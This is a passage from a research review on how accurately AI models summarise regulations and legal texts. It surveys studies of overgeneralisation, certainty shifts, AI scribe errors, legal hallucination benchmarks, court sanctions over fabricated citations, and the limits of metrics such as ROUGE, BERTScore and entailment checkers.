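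For the full medical articles, the researchers compared the AI summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new studies for clinicians. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the share of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the share without one, so broad conclusions were not necessarily five times as common in the AI summaries. If 30% of human summaries had one, for example, this ratio would mean that about 68% of AI summaries did.

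The odds of a broad conclusion also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommended the lowest setting for important summaries.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have fully repeated this study on 2026 models. The closest work, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models changed how certain a text sounds. In one of its examples, a radiology report suggests lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase presents it as the explanation.

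In the study, models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrote the scientific ones as news and simplified the medical ones for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each version with its source without being told which was which. Its judgements tracked the average of the 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did. But the annotators agreed only weakly with each other, so judging small shifts in certainty is partly a matter of opinion.

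Certainty changed in up to 75% of the news versions. Using larger models did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and nearly 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In medical paraphrasing, the rate for the same three models was 19% to 27%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it in about two-thirds of the news versions where it changed certainty.

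Rates were lower when the models worked on whole documents. When they summarised academic abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty. For radiology reports, 2% to 5% of the matched sentences did. These results are less reliable because the researchers had not validated the document-level measure against human judgements.

Contrary to the earlier advice, they found that setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion in every model they tested, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two studies used different models and starting temperatures. They also measured different things, since a claim can become broader without sounding more certain. A firm therefore has no good reason to expect that temperature 0 alone will preserve a regulation's limits in a summary.

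When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, changes in the news versions fell from 64% to 42%. The models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but that balance across summaries is little help to someone relying on only one.

A smaller check gave more encouraging results. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts from Peters and Chin-Yee's study on their own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad statements did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and it covered only one article.

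### When a broader summary is appropriate

Grawitch mainly objects to calling these changes errors. He argues that abstracts in leading journals are unusually cautious, and that scientists routinely draw wider conclusions in the discussion sections of the same papers. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so some broadening may be appropriate. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee showed that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not which departures are unreasonable.

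Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that broad statements can be justified by the evidence and useful to the public, but they compared summaries with their sources and did not judge whether any particular statement was true. They argue that a model asked only for a summary should not make broader claims than the source's authors, who may have held back for lack of evidence.

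Belem and colleagues' results suggest that genre is only part of the explanation. Even when they asked models only to paraphrase a scientific sentence, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases. News versions of the same findings differed from the papers in 24% of cases when journalists wrote them and in 44% to 75% when models did, although the journalists worked under different conditions.

The objection is weaker for regulations, because a compliance officer who asks what Article 33 requires does not want a reasonable extension of it. A summary can safely drop a limit only if the limit cannot affect its readers, as with the reference to Article 55 in a guide for Irish dental practices.

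### AI notes of medical consultations

Medicine is another regulated field where a professional signs the text and others act on it. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings, many with actors as patients, and others were scripts the researchers wrote.

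An AI model searched the notes for errors, proposed 13,678, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a patient's record might have prevented, 24.8% of notes had surviving errors.

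Some of the errors closely resemble distortions of legal rules:

- A clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed, which turned "or" into "and".
- A heart test that reception still had to arrange appeared as already done.
- A clinician told a patient to seek urgent help for sudden weight gain, and the note attached this warning to routine follow-up.
- A patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg as the dose, which halved the limit.

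Wrong content made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. In earlier audits of AI notes, human reviewers classified 54% to 86% of errors as omissions. Fox and colleagues argue that different reviewing standards could explain a gap of that size.

The researchers tested this by reviewing a fifth of the notes again. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed errors and upheld 32 of 33, which suggests that most of the 618 are real. But they also accepted as errors all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

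Human notes are not an error-free baseline either. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their comparison used a different standard, so it does not show that the scribes were more accurate than the clinicians.

### Possible causes

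**Length limits.** A 17-word summary cannot include every condition of a decree. Fernández García and colleagues attribute their vague or unfinished summaries to length limits during training, but did not test this separately. Belem and colleagues compared sources with rewrites of similar length and found that shortening did not fully explain the changes in certainty.

The kind of wording may also affect what a model cuts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising transcripts removed mainly conversational expressions of doubt, not formal ones. Formal legal wording might therefore survive better. But "where feasible" limits a duty rather than expressing doubt, so the finding may not apply to it.

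Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific sentences when it paraphrased them and 75% when it rewrote them as news. But when Belem and colleagues asked five models to rewrite radiology sentences so that patients could understand them, four of the five changed certainty less often than in an ordinary paraphrase. The researchers did not test whether simplifying a text removes exceptions, which is the greater worry with a regulation.

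**Long inputs.** A model cannot summarise text that was cut to fit its input limit. The Spanish team's trained models could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so the team cut off the ends of long documents. Newer models accept far more, but a longer text also gives a model more to choose from. Peters and Chin-Yee's results fit this idea. DeepSeek's odds of a broad conclusion were about three times the source's for abstracts and about 41 times for full articles. However, the full articles were different texts and used a different prompt, so the difference may not be due to length. Retrieving selected passages shortens the input, but on the American agency documents it did no better than good methods of dividing up the whole text.

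When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. A firm that turns a summary into a briefing, and the briefing into a procedure, may therefore add distortions at each step.

The popular explanations that blame training are still conjecture. Chin-Yee suggested in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models inherit broad claims from their training texts. Peters added that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Earlier researchers found that training on such ratings made models sound more certain when answering questions, but Belem and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that it causes the changes in rewriting. They also tested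 whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful link.

Models may also write overly broad summaries because they misread the source. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models understood generic statements more broadly than scientists did. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt backfired because mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they have not tested this.

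### What carries over to regulations

The rates for summaries of science do not transfer to regulations, because two of the three signs that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are normal in law. "The controller shall notify" is already a general statement in the present tense. Under their scheme, a faithful summary of Article 33 and one that dropped the exception would both count as broad.

Errors in legal summaries may also run in a different direction. Dropping a limit usually makes a scientific claim stronger, but a legal summary can also weaken a rule, and neither the science studies nor the scribe census measured how often models do that. Belem and colleagues list law among the fields that still need testing. Patricia Thaine, who runs Private AI, made a similar point about other languages in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. That matters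 for EU law because the EU has 24 official languages.

Some of the scribes' errors, such as names invented because a recording was inaudible, have no close equivalent in summaries of regulations, which start from clean written text. But a summary in either field could swap "or" for "and" or present a possible step as a completed one, and the science studies show that models can also drop limits from clean text.

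AI summaries may be especially likely to drop or change limits in familiar rules. Belem and colleagues suggest that certainty changed less in radiology because a model has no prior information about an individual patient, whereas it may replace a general scientific claim with wording it has seen before. If so, a model summarising Article 33 might repeat the popular version, "report breaches within 72 hours", but it would have less familiar wording to substitute when summarising an obscure Spanish notice. A researcher could test this by comparing summaries of well-known and little-known provisions of similar length and structure.

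## What legal hallucination studies and court cases have found

Researchers have tested how well AI models answer legal questions far more often than how well they summarise legal texts. Courts have meanwhile produced a record of their own, in decisions about lawyers and litigants who filed AI-written text without checking it. The same three failures appear in both, and Article 33 can illustrate them:

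- A memo cites an invented authority, such as "Article 33(8)" of the GDPR. The article has only five paragraphs.
- A memo contains a false quotation. It puts "within 72 hours of the breach" in quotation marks and attributes the words to Article 33(1), which does not contain them.
- A memo misrepresents a real authority by citing Article 33(1) for a duty to report every breach.

Anyone can catch an invented paragraph by looking it up, or a false quotation by searching the article for the words. Misrepresentation takes longer to catch because someone has to read the provision and compare it with the claim. A summary that drops an exception or weakens a duty misrepresents a real provision, so the evidence on misrepresentation matters most for regulations.

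### Asking models about the law

The best-known early figures come from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested general-purpose models with questions about American court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives the range as 58% to 82%. All of these models are now obsolete, but the scoring method is still instructive.

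In one task, a model received a case's citation and year and had to state the case's main holding, the point of law it decided. The researchers compared two answers from the same model and counted a hallucination when the answers disagreed. This method saves lawyers from reading every case, but it misses any mistake the model makes in both answers.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of these answers against the decisions. The comparison of paired answers had flagged 185 of them, but the team accepted only 42 of the 300 as correct, so at least 73 wrong answers had passed the comparison. A check that doesn't involve reading the source can therefore miss many errors. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the 300 answers came from a single task and the team had favoured answers that the comparison had passed.

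Commercial legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes the answer from those passages rather than from memory. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and vendors had promised that it would largely remove hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a database.

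The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

The team first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. It then sorted the correct answers by how they used sources:

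- A grounded answer cites relevant legal sources that support its key statements.
- A misgrounded answer cites a source but misinterprets it, or cites one that does not apply.
- An ungrounded answer gives no source for its key statements.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that the source it cited didn't support it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this protection.

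Misgrounding is therefore narrower than misrepresenting an authority. "Controllers must document every breach, under Article 34" would be misgrounded, because the duty is real but comes from Article 33. "Controllers must report every breach, under Article 33" would be incorrect. The headline rates combine misgrounded and incorrect answers.

Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and 17% hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning it refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no source. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% of the questions and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX, so searching a database reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

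Many of the errors came with real citations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for opinions by a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it linked to was still good law, but the answer relied on that case's description of the old test. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

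Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To find one, a user has to open the source, understand it, judge whether it is authoritative and compare it with the answer.

The results describe products as they were in early 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé nor Thomson Reuters's current CoCounsel, both from 2025. Both vendors disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed a lower rate, but a legal technology site quoted by LLRX complains that the vendors have kept their data private. The scoring also involved judgement, and when a second person relabelled answers as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, the labels matched 85.4% of the time.

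### Tests of newer models

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) took most of their legal questions from the set that Magesh and colleagues had built, and added 50 modelled on Californian bar exams. They turned each question into a conversation by having a language model ask two follow-up questions. The model under test had to give a source for every factual claim. Another model then looked up each source, read it and decided whether it existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed on either point counted as a hallucination. For the legal part, the team sampled up to 1,500 claims per model.

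With web search, 33.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims failed, compared with 44.8% without it. Web search did not help GPT-5.2, which failed on 35.6% of claims with it and 33.5% without. The lowest failure rate on legal claims, 25.7%, came from GPT-5.2 without search and with high reasoning effort.

Claims that the source did not support were far more common than wrong references in every subject and for every model. The full breakdown covers only questions about scientific research. There, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the source still did not support 29.5% of its claims. For GPT-5.2 with search, the rates were 6.4% and 51.6%. Part of the gap between the two rates comes from papers that the models could not open as PDFs, which is less of a problem with legislation on official websites.

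The model used to judge the claims was fallible. On a sample of research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

A benchmark on Chinese law goes further in separating types of error. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested AI agents, systems that plan their own steps and use tools such as a search engine for statutes. Their 3,414 questions and exercises come from existing tests and China's national judicial examination. They defined 27 error types, several of which correspond closely to distortions in summaries:

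- "Exception omission" means leaving out an exception, defence or limiting condition. An example is discussing liability for breach of contract without mentioning that events beyond a party's control can excuse it.
- "Element misstatement" means identifying the right legal concept but getting one of its conditions wrong.
- "Out-of-context quoting" means quoting part of a provision and leaving out words that limit it. In their example, a rule on when a loan contract is formed loses the phrase "between natural persons", so it appears to cover companies too.

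In an answer to a legal question, an omitted exception counts as an error only if it decides the outcome. An answer that omits the exception in Article 33 is wrong if the question concerns a lost laptop with strong encryption, but the omission makes no difference if the question concerns stolen hospital records. The test of materiality for summaries is similar, but someone writing a summary has no question to supply the facts and does not know which of these cases the reader will face.

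The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. That figure covers all 27 error types, so it does not show how often the system dropped an exception. The questions were also unusually hard, because the team kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had each failed it four times.

When the agents reached the right answer, an average of 68% of those attempts still contained an error about the law in the reasoning. A compliance officer who asks an agent whether to report a breach may get the right advice along with a misstated rule, and then apply that rule to the next breach.

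Liu and colleagues tested drafting instead of question answering. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the default ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models did not exist or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The researchers call these rates a lower bound because they did not check whether the real cases supported the claims.

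### Why these are not error rates for summaries

| Study | Task | What the rate counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dahl and colleagues | Questions about US cases, answered from memory | Answers | 58% to 88%, depending on the model |
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 questions on US law | Answers that are incorrect or misgrounded | 17% to 33% for commercial tools |
| Fan and colleagues | Legal conversations with sources | Claims with a wrong or unsupportive source | 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
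| Zhou and colleagues | Hard questions on Chinese law | Attempts with at least one error | 89.0% for the best system |
| Liu and colleagues | Drafting US legal documents | Citations that do not exist or have the wrong name | 1.23% to about 25%, depending on the model |

The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. Suppose each claim in a summary independently has a probability *p* of being wrong. A summary with *n* claims then contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, about 40% of ten-claim summaries contain an error, so the same model could have an error rate of 5% or 40%, depending on whether researchers count claims or summaries.

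Answering a question is also harder than summarising in that the model has to find the law. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as misgrounded if the tool retrieved a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even if the model reported that case accurately. A model that is given the text of Article 33 cannot make this mistake. False premises and deliberately difficult questions raise the error rates further. A summary of a supplied text should therefore contain fewer outright errors than the table might suggest.

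Omissions can inflate accuracy scores. Magesh and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it was accurate but covered only part of the question. Fan and colleagues extracted claims from the model's output, so their method could not detect omissions. Under either method, a text that accurately described the duty to notify but omitted the duty to record every breach could get a perfect score.

Magesh and colleagues also scored answers for truth rather than faithfulness. By their standard, an accurate summary of an overruled case would be wrong if it presented the case as current law.

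### How well AI can check legal citations

An AI checker might help if misrepresentation is harder for people to find. Liu and colleagues built a test for such checkers from 1,000 excerpts of American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. They planted errors in half the excerpts and added the 300 model-written holdings they had checked by hand. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of each type of error that the checkers found.

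| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation does not exist | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Case name and citation do not match | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

All three checkers found misrepresentations less often than any other error in the table. The only error GPT-5 found less often was wrong page numbers, which are not in the table. It found 52.8% of them, partly because many free copies of court opinions do not show the official page numbers.

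GPT-5 was thorough, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a known error, so about six in ten of its warnings counted as false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, missed more errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained a known error. Some false alarms arose because a real case was missing from CourtListener. Others led the team to more than ten small mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

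The planted errors may not resemble those in real filings. For instance, the team created each false quotation by replacing one or two words with synonyms, so "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". However, nearly two-thirds of the misrepresentations were holdings that models had actually gotten wrong.

A checker would have one advantage with regulations, because official texts are usually free and complete. But it would still have to determine whether the text supports the claim, and these checkers did worst at that step.

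### What Charlotin's database records

The main source on AI errors in court is a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He does not try to record every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

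The database listed 1,522 cases, with the newest decision dated 29 May 2026. The latest 50 decisions were dated within an 11-day span, and at that pace the total would have passed 2,000 by mid-September.

Charlotin classifies the material as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and a decision can fall into more than one category. The latest 50 decisions break down as follows:

| Type of problem | Decisions | Decisions with no other type |
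| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated material | 42 | 12 |
| Misrepresented authority | 28 | 1 |
| False quotation | 14 | 4 |
| Not classified | 2 | Not applicable |

More than half of the 50 cases involved people without a lawyer. Twelve ended with a warning, 11 list no outcome, and only five list a sum of money, the largest about $22,700, so an entry does not always mean a sanction. The database also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI errors that no court noticed, or how many used AI without errors.

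Nearly all the entries concern case law. Only six of the 50 involve what Charlotin calls a "legal norm", such as a statute or regulation, and only three of those involve a real norm that someone misrepresented. In one of the three, *Cork v Smith* (England, May 2026), a lawyer relied on three fabricated norms and misrepresented a fourth. The court publicly admonished the lawyer and referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator. Another is *H.C. v. Contreras* (California, May 2026). Its entry lists one fabricated case and one misrepresented norm, and names both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI. The appeal court reversed the judgment.

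*Butler v. Fidelity*, from New York, is the only decision in which misrepresentation appears alone. A woman representing herself misrepresented one case, and the court warned her.

### From invented cases to misstated ones

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer's brief cited seven cases that did not exist. The citation for one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", led to a different case. The brief also named a real judge as a member of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*.

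Removing an invented case does not necessarily repair a brief. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal lawsuit in Oregon over a family winery, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. A citation checker would have had nothing to flag, although readers had even less reason to believe the statements. The same could happen to a compliance memo if someone removes a nonexistent article number but keeps the duty attributed to it.

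In early 2026, a federal appeals court wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that hallucination now often appears as "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases" (Elrod, 2026). The court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the brief, but listed no invented case. The brief claimed, for example, that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when the decision had upheld it. It also said the other side had not served a certain motion, when it had.

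The lawyer first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges then looked through the case summaries on three free legal websites and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief, had checked nothing and had been evasive about it, and they fined her $2,500.

The same failure occurred with a specialist product in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed lawyer was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for leading others in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to it. The judges grew suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

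Every authority in the three passages that the court questioned was real, but none contained the words in quotation marks. One false quotation came with a reference to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, so it is the closest of these examples to a misquoted regulation. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, but the court had upheld that sentence. The brief relied on another case in which the defendant had admitted being a leader and won on a narrow point about how to count the people involved.

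The court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". It refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him and sent its opinion to the officials who discipline lawyers. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. The lawyer accepted that AI had produced the errors, but one brief is not enough to establish how often CoCounsel makes them.

The filings in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 case, contained all three failures. Two Tennessee lawyers submitted more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. They also cited sources that did not contain the words the lawyers quoted or did not support their arguments.

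### Whether courts undercount misrepresentation

In the latest 50 decisions Charlotin lists, fabrications outnumber misrepresentations 42 to 28. AI users may file more invented cases than misstated ones, or courts may miss many of the misstated ones because finding them requires reading the cited authority.

The overlap between the categories fits the second explanation. Of the 28 decisions with a misrepresentation, 26 also involve fabricated material. A judge who cannot find a cited case has a reason to read the others closely, but may never suspect a brief that cites only real cases. However, the same overlap would appear if careless filers tend to make both kinds of mistake, which they may.

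The entry rules also make the database more likely to include fabricated cases than misstated ones. A citation to a case that doesn't exist is strong evidence of AI use, whereas lawyers were overstating real cases long before ChatGPT. If a judge treats a misstated case as ordinary bad advocacy and never mentions AI, the decision is not included.

Better evidence comes from studies in which someone checked every answer or claim, whether or not it looked suspicious. Fan and colleagues found many more unsupported claims than wrong references, while court cases show the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues read the cases behind 300 answers and found dozens of errors that a less thorough check had passed. The AI checkers in their study found nearly all the invented citations but missed between a sixth and two-fifths of misrepresentations.

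None of these studies used a representative sample of court filings. A claim that fails in a test may also be too trivial for a judge to mention, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a case supports an argument. Undercounting is therefore likely, but its extent is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having lawyers read every authority cited in a random sample of filings, including ones nobody had questioned. Comparing filings from before and after 2022 would help separate AI errors from the exaggerations lawyers have always made.

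### A government report

Nobody has a comparable database for compliance memos, consultants' reports or internal guidance, which rarely come before a judge. The best-known example is Deloitte's 2025 review, for Australia's employment department, of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, happened to notice that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

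Deloitte repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000 and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

As in many of the court cases, the errors that came to light were ones a reader could catch by looking for a source and not finding it. Rudge would have had no such clue from a report that cited only real laws and judgments but left out their exceptions.

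## Overlap, entailment and question-answering metrics

Comparing a summary with a regulation by hand takes time, so researchers have built metrics, which are programs that compare the summary with another text and return a score, usually between 0 and 1. Some metrics compare the summary with its source, and others compare it with a reference, a human-written summary that researchers treat as correct.

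| Family | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap (ROUGE, 2004) | Summary and reference | How many words or word sequences the two share | Precision, recall and F1 | Old, but researchers still report it |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore, 2020) | Summary and reference | How close each word is in meaning to its nearest match | Precision, recall and F1 | Old, but researchers still report it |
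| Entailment (SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, HHEM; 2022 to 2024) | Summary and source | How strongly the source supports the summary | A support score | The main family in current use, apart from AI judges |
| Question answering (QAGS, QuestEval; 2020 and 2021) | Summary and source | Whether both texts give the same answers to the same questions | An agreement score | Mostly of historical interest |

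### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts the single words that a summary shares with its reference. Recall is that count divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the count divided by the number of words in the summary. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a study of medical AI, uses the recall form.

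Suppose the reference is "controllers must report breaches within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely", an 11-word simplification of Article 33 that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The last row of the table shows the scores for a faithful paraphrase, "controllers have to tell the regulator about breaches inside 72 hours except where harm is improbable".

| Summary | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
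| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Within 72 hours" moved to the end | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Must" becomes "may" | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Unlikely" becomes "likely" | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Exception dropped | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The only correct summary has the lowest ROUGE-1 score. The one with a perfect score reads "controllers must report breaches unless harm is unlikely within 72 hours", which would exempt a controller from reporting a breach that will cause harm only after a month. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and weights every word equally, so replacing any one word in this sentence lowers the score by the same amount, whether or not it changes the duty.

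ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead. It lowers the score of the reordered sentence to 0.80, but the version with "may" also scores 0.80 and the faithful paraphrase falls to 0.16. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It gives the "may" version, the version without the exception and the paraphrase the same scores as ROUGE-1 does.

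ROUGE made more sense when summarisation programs mostly copied sentences from the source. It also needs a reference summary, and a compliance team that already had a correct summary of a rule would have little use for another. A team could still write a few references to compare models, but the scores may not separate good models from bad ones. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), the generative models' average ROUGE and BERTScore results differed from an older method's by only about 0.04. Reviewers reported that many of the summaries cited judgments or legal literature that did not exist.

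### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore was meant to solve the paraphrase problem. It uses a language model to turn each word, or part of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in that sentence. It then compares every word in the summary with every word in the reference by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. Precision averages each summary word's highest similarity to any word in the reference. Recall averages each reference word's highest similarity to any word in the summary, and F1 combines the two as before.

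Metrics that compare embeddings can give "regulator" credit for matching "authority". But words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, including pairs such as "must" and "may" or "controller" and "processor". A substitution that changes a reader's duty can therefore score much like a harmless synonym.

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) planted a factual error in every sentence of the reference summaries by replacing a few words, and found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell only minimally. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) damaged summaries of financial reports in three ways: dropping words, having a model replace words, and swapping neighbouring words. BERTScore rated the undamaged version higher 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. ROUGE-1 gave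 identical scores before and after the swaps.

Both metrics remain common. *Information Satisfaction*, a paper on whether a summary suits a particular reader, included them in its tests in August 2026. They can show roughly whether two texts cover the same subject, but not whether the texts impose the same duty.

### Asking whether the source supports the summary

An entailment model takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When the model is used to check a summary, the premise comes from the source and the hypothesis is usually one sentence of the summary, so nobody has to write a reference summary.

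**SummaC** pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and scores each pair. Its simpler version, SummaC-ZS, averages the best scores for each summary sentence. SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer to turn the whole spread of scores for each summary sentence into one number. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) used SummaC to score summaries of Indian court judgments, along with a measure of whether the names of people, organisations and places were correct.

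**AlignScore** was trained on a wider range of tasks. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that its training data comprised 4.7 million examples from entailment, question answering, fact checking and summarisation. AlignScore divides a long source into chunks, scores each summary sentence against each chunk, and again averages the sentences' best scores.

MiniCheck addresses sentences that contain several facts. A summary sentence about Article 33 may combine the duty from paragraph 1 with the record-keeping rule from paragraph 5, and it is supported only if both parts are. MiniCheck uses generated documents in which a model must check several facts in a claim, each against several sentences. It also uses claims generated from human-written documents and paired with portions of those documents. FaithLens still used MiniCheck and AlignScore for comparison in December 2025.

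**HHEM**, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, scores a summary against a passage from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent). It comes from Vectara, which sells software for searching and answering questions from business documents. Vectara recommends a threshold of 0.5, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

Even a perfect entailment model would pass a summary that weakens a duty or leaves one out, because it tests only whether the source entails the summary, not the reverse. Real models also miss some of the distortions they should catch. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical trials, the best entailment score correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness across 51 summaries. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which a hallucination detector should find.

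### Asking both texts the same questions

QAGS uses questions to check a summary against its source. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes a question that each one answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the program scores how well the answers match.

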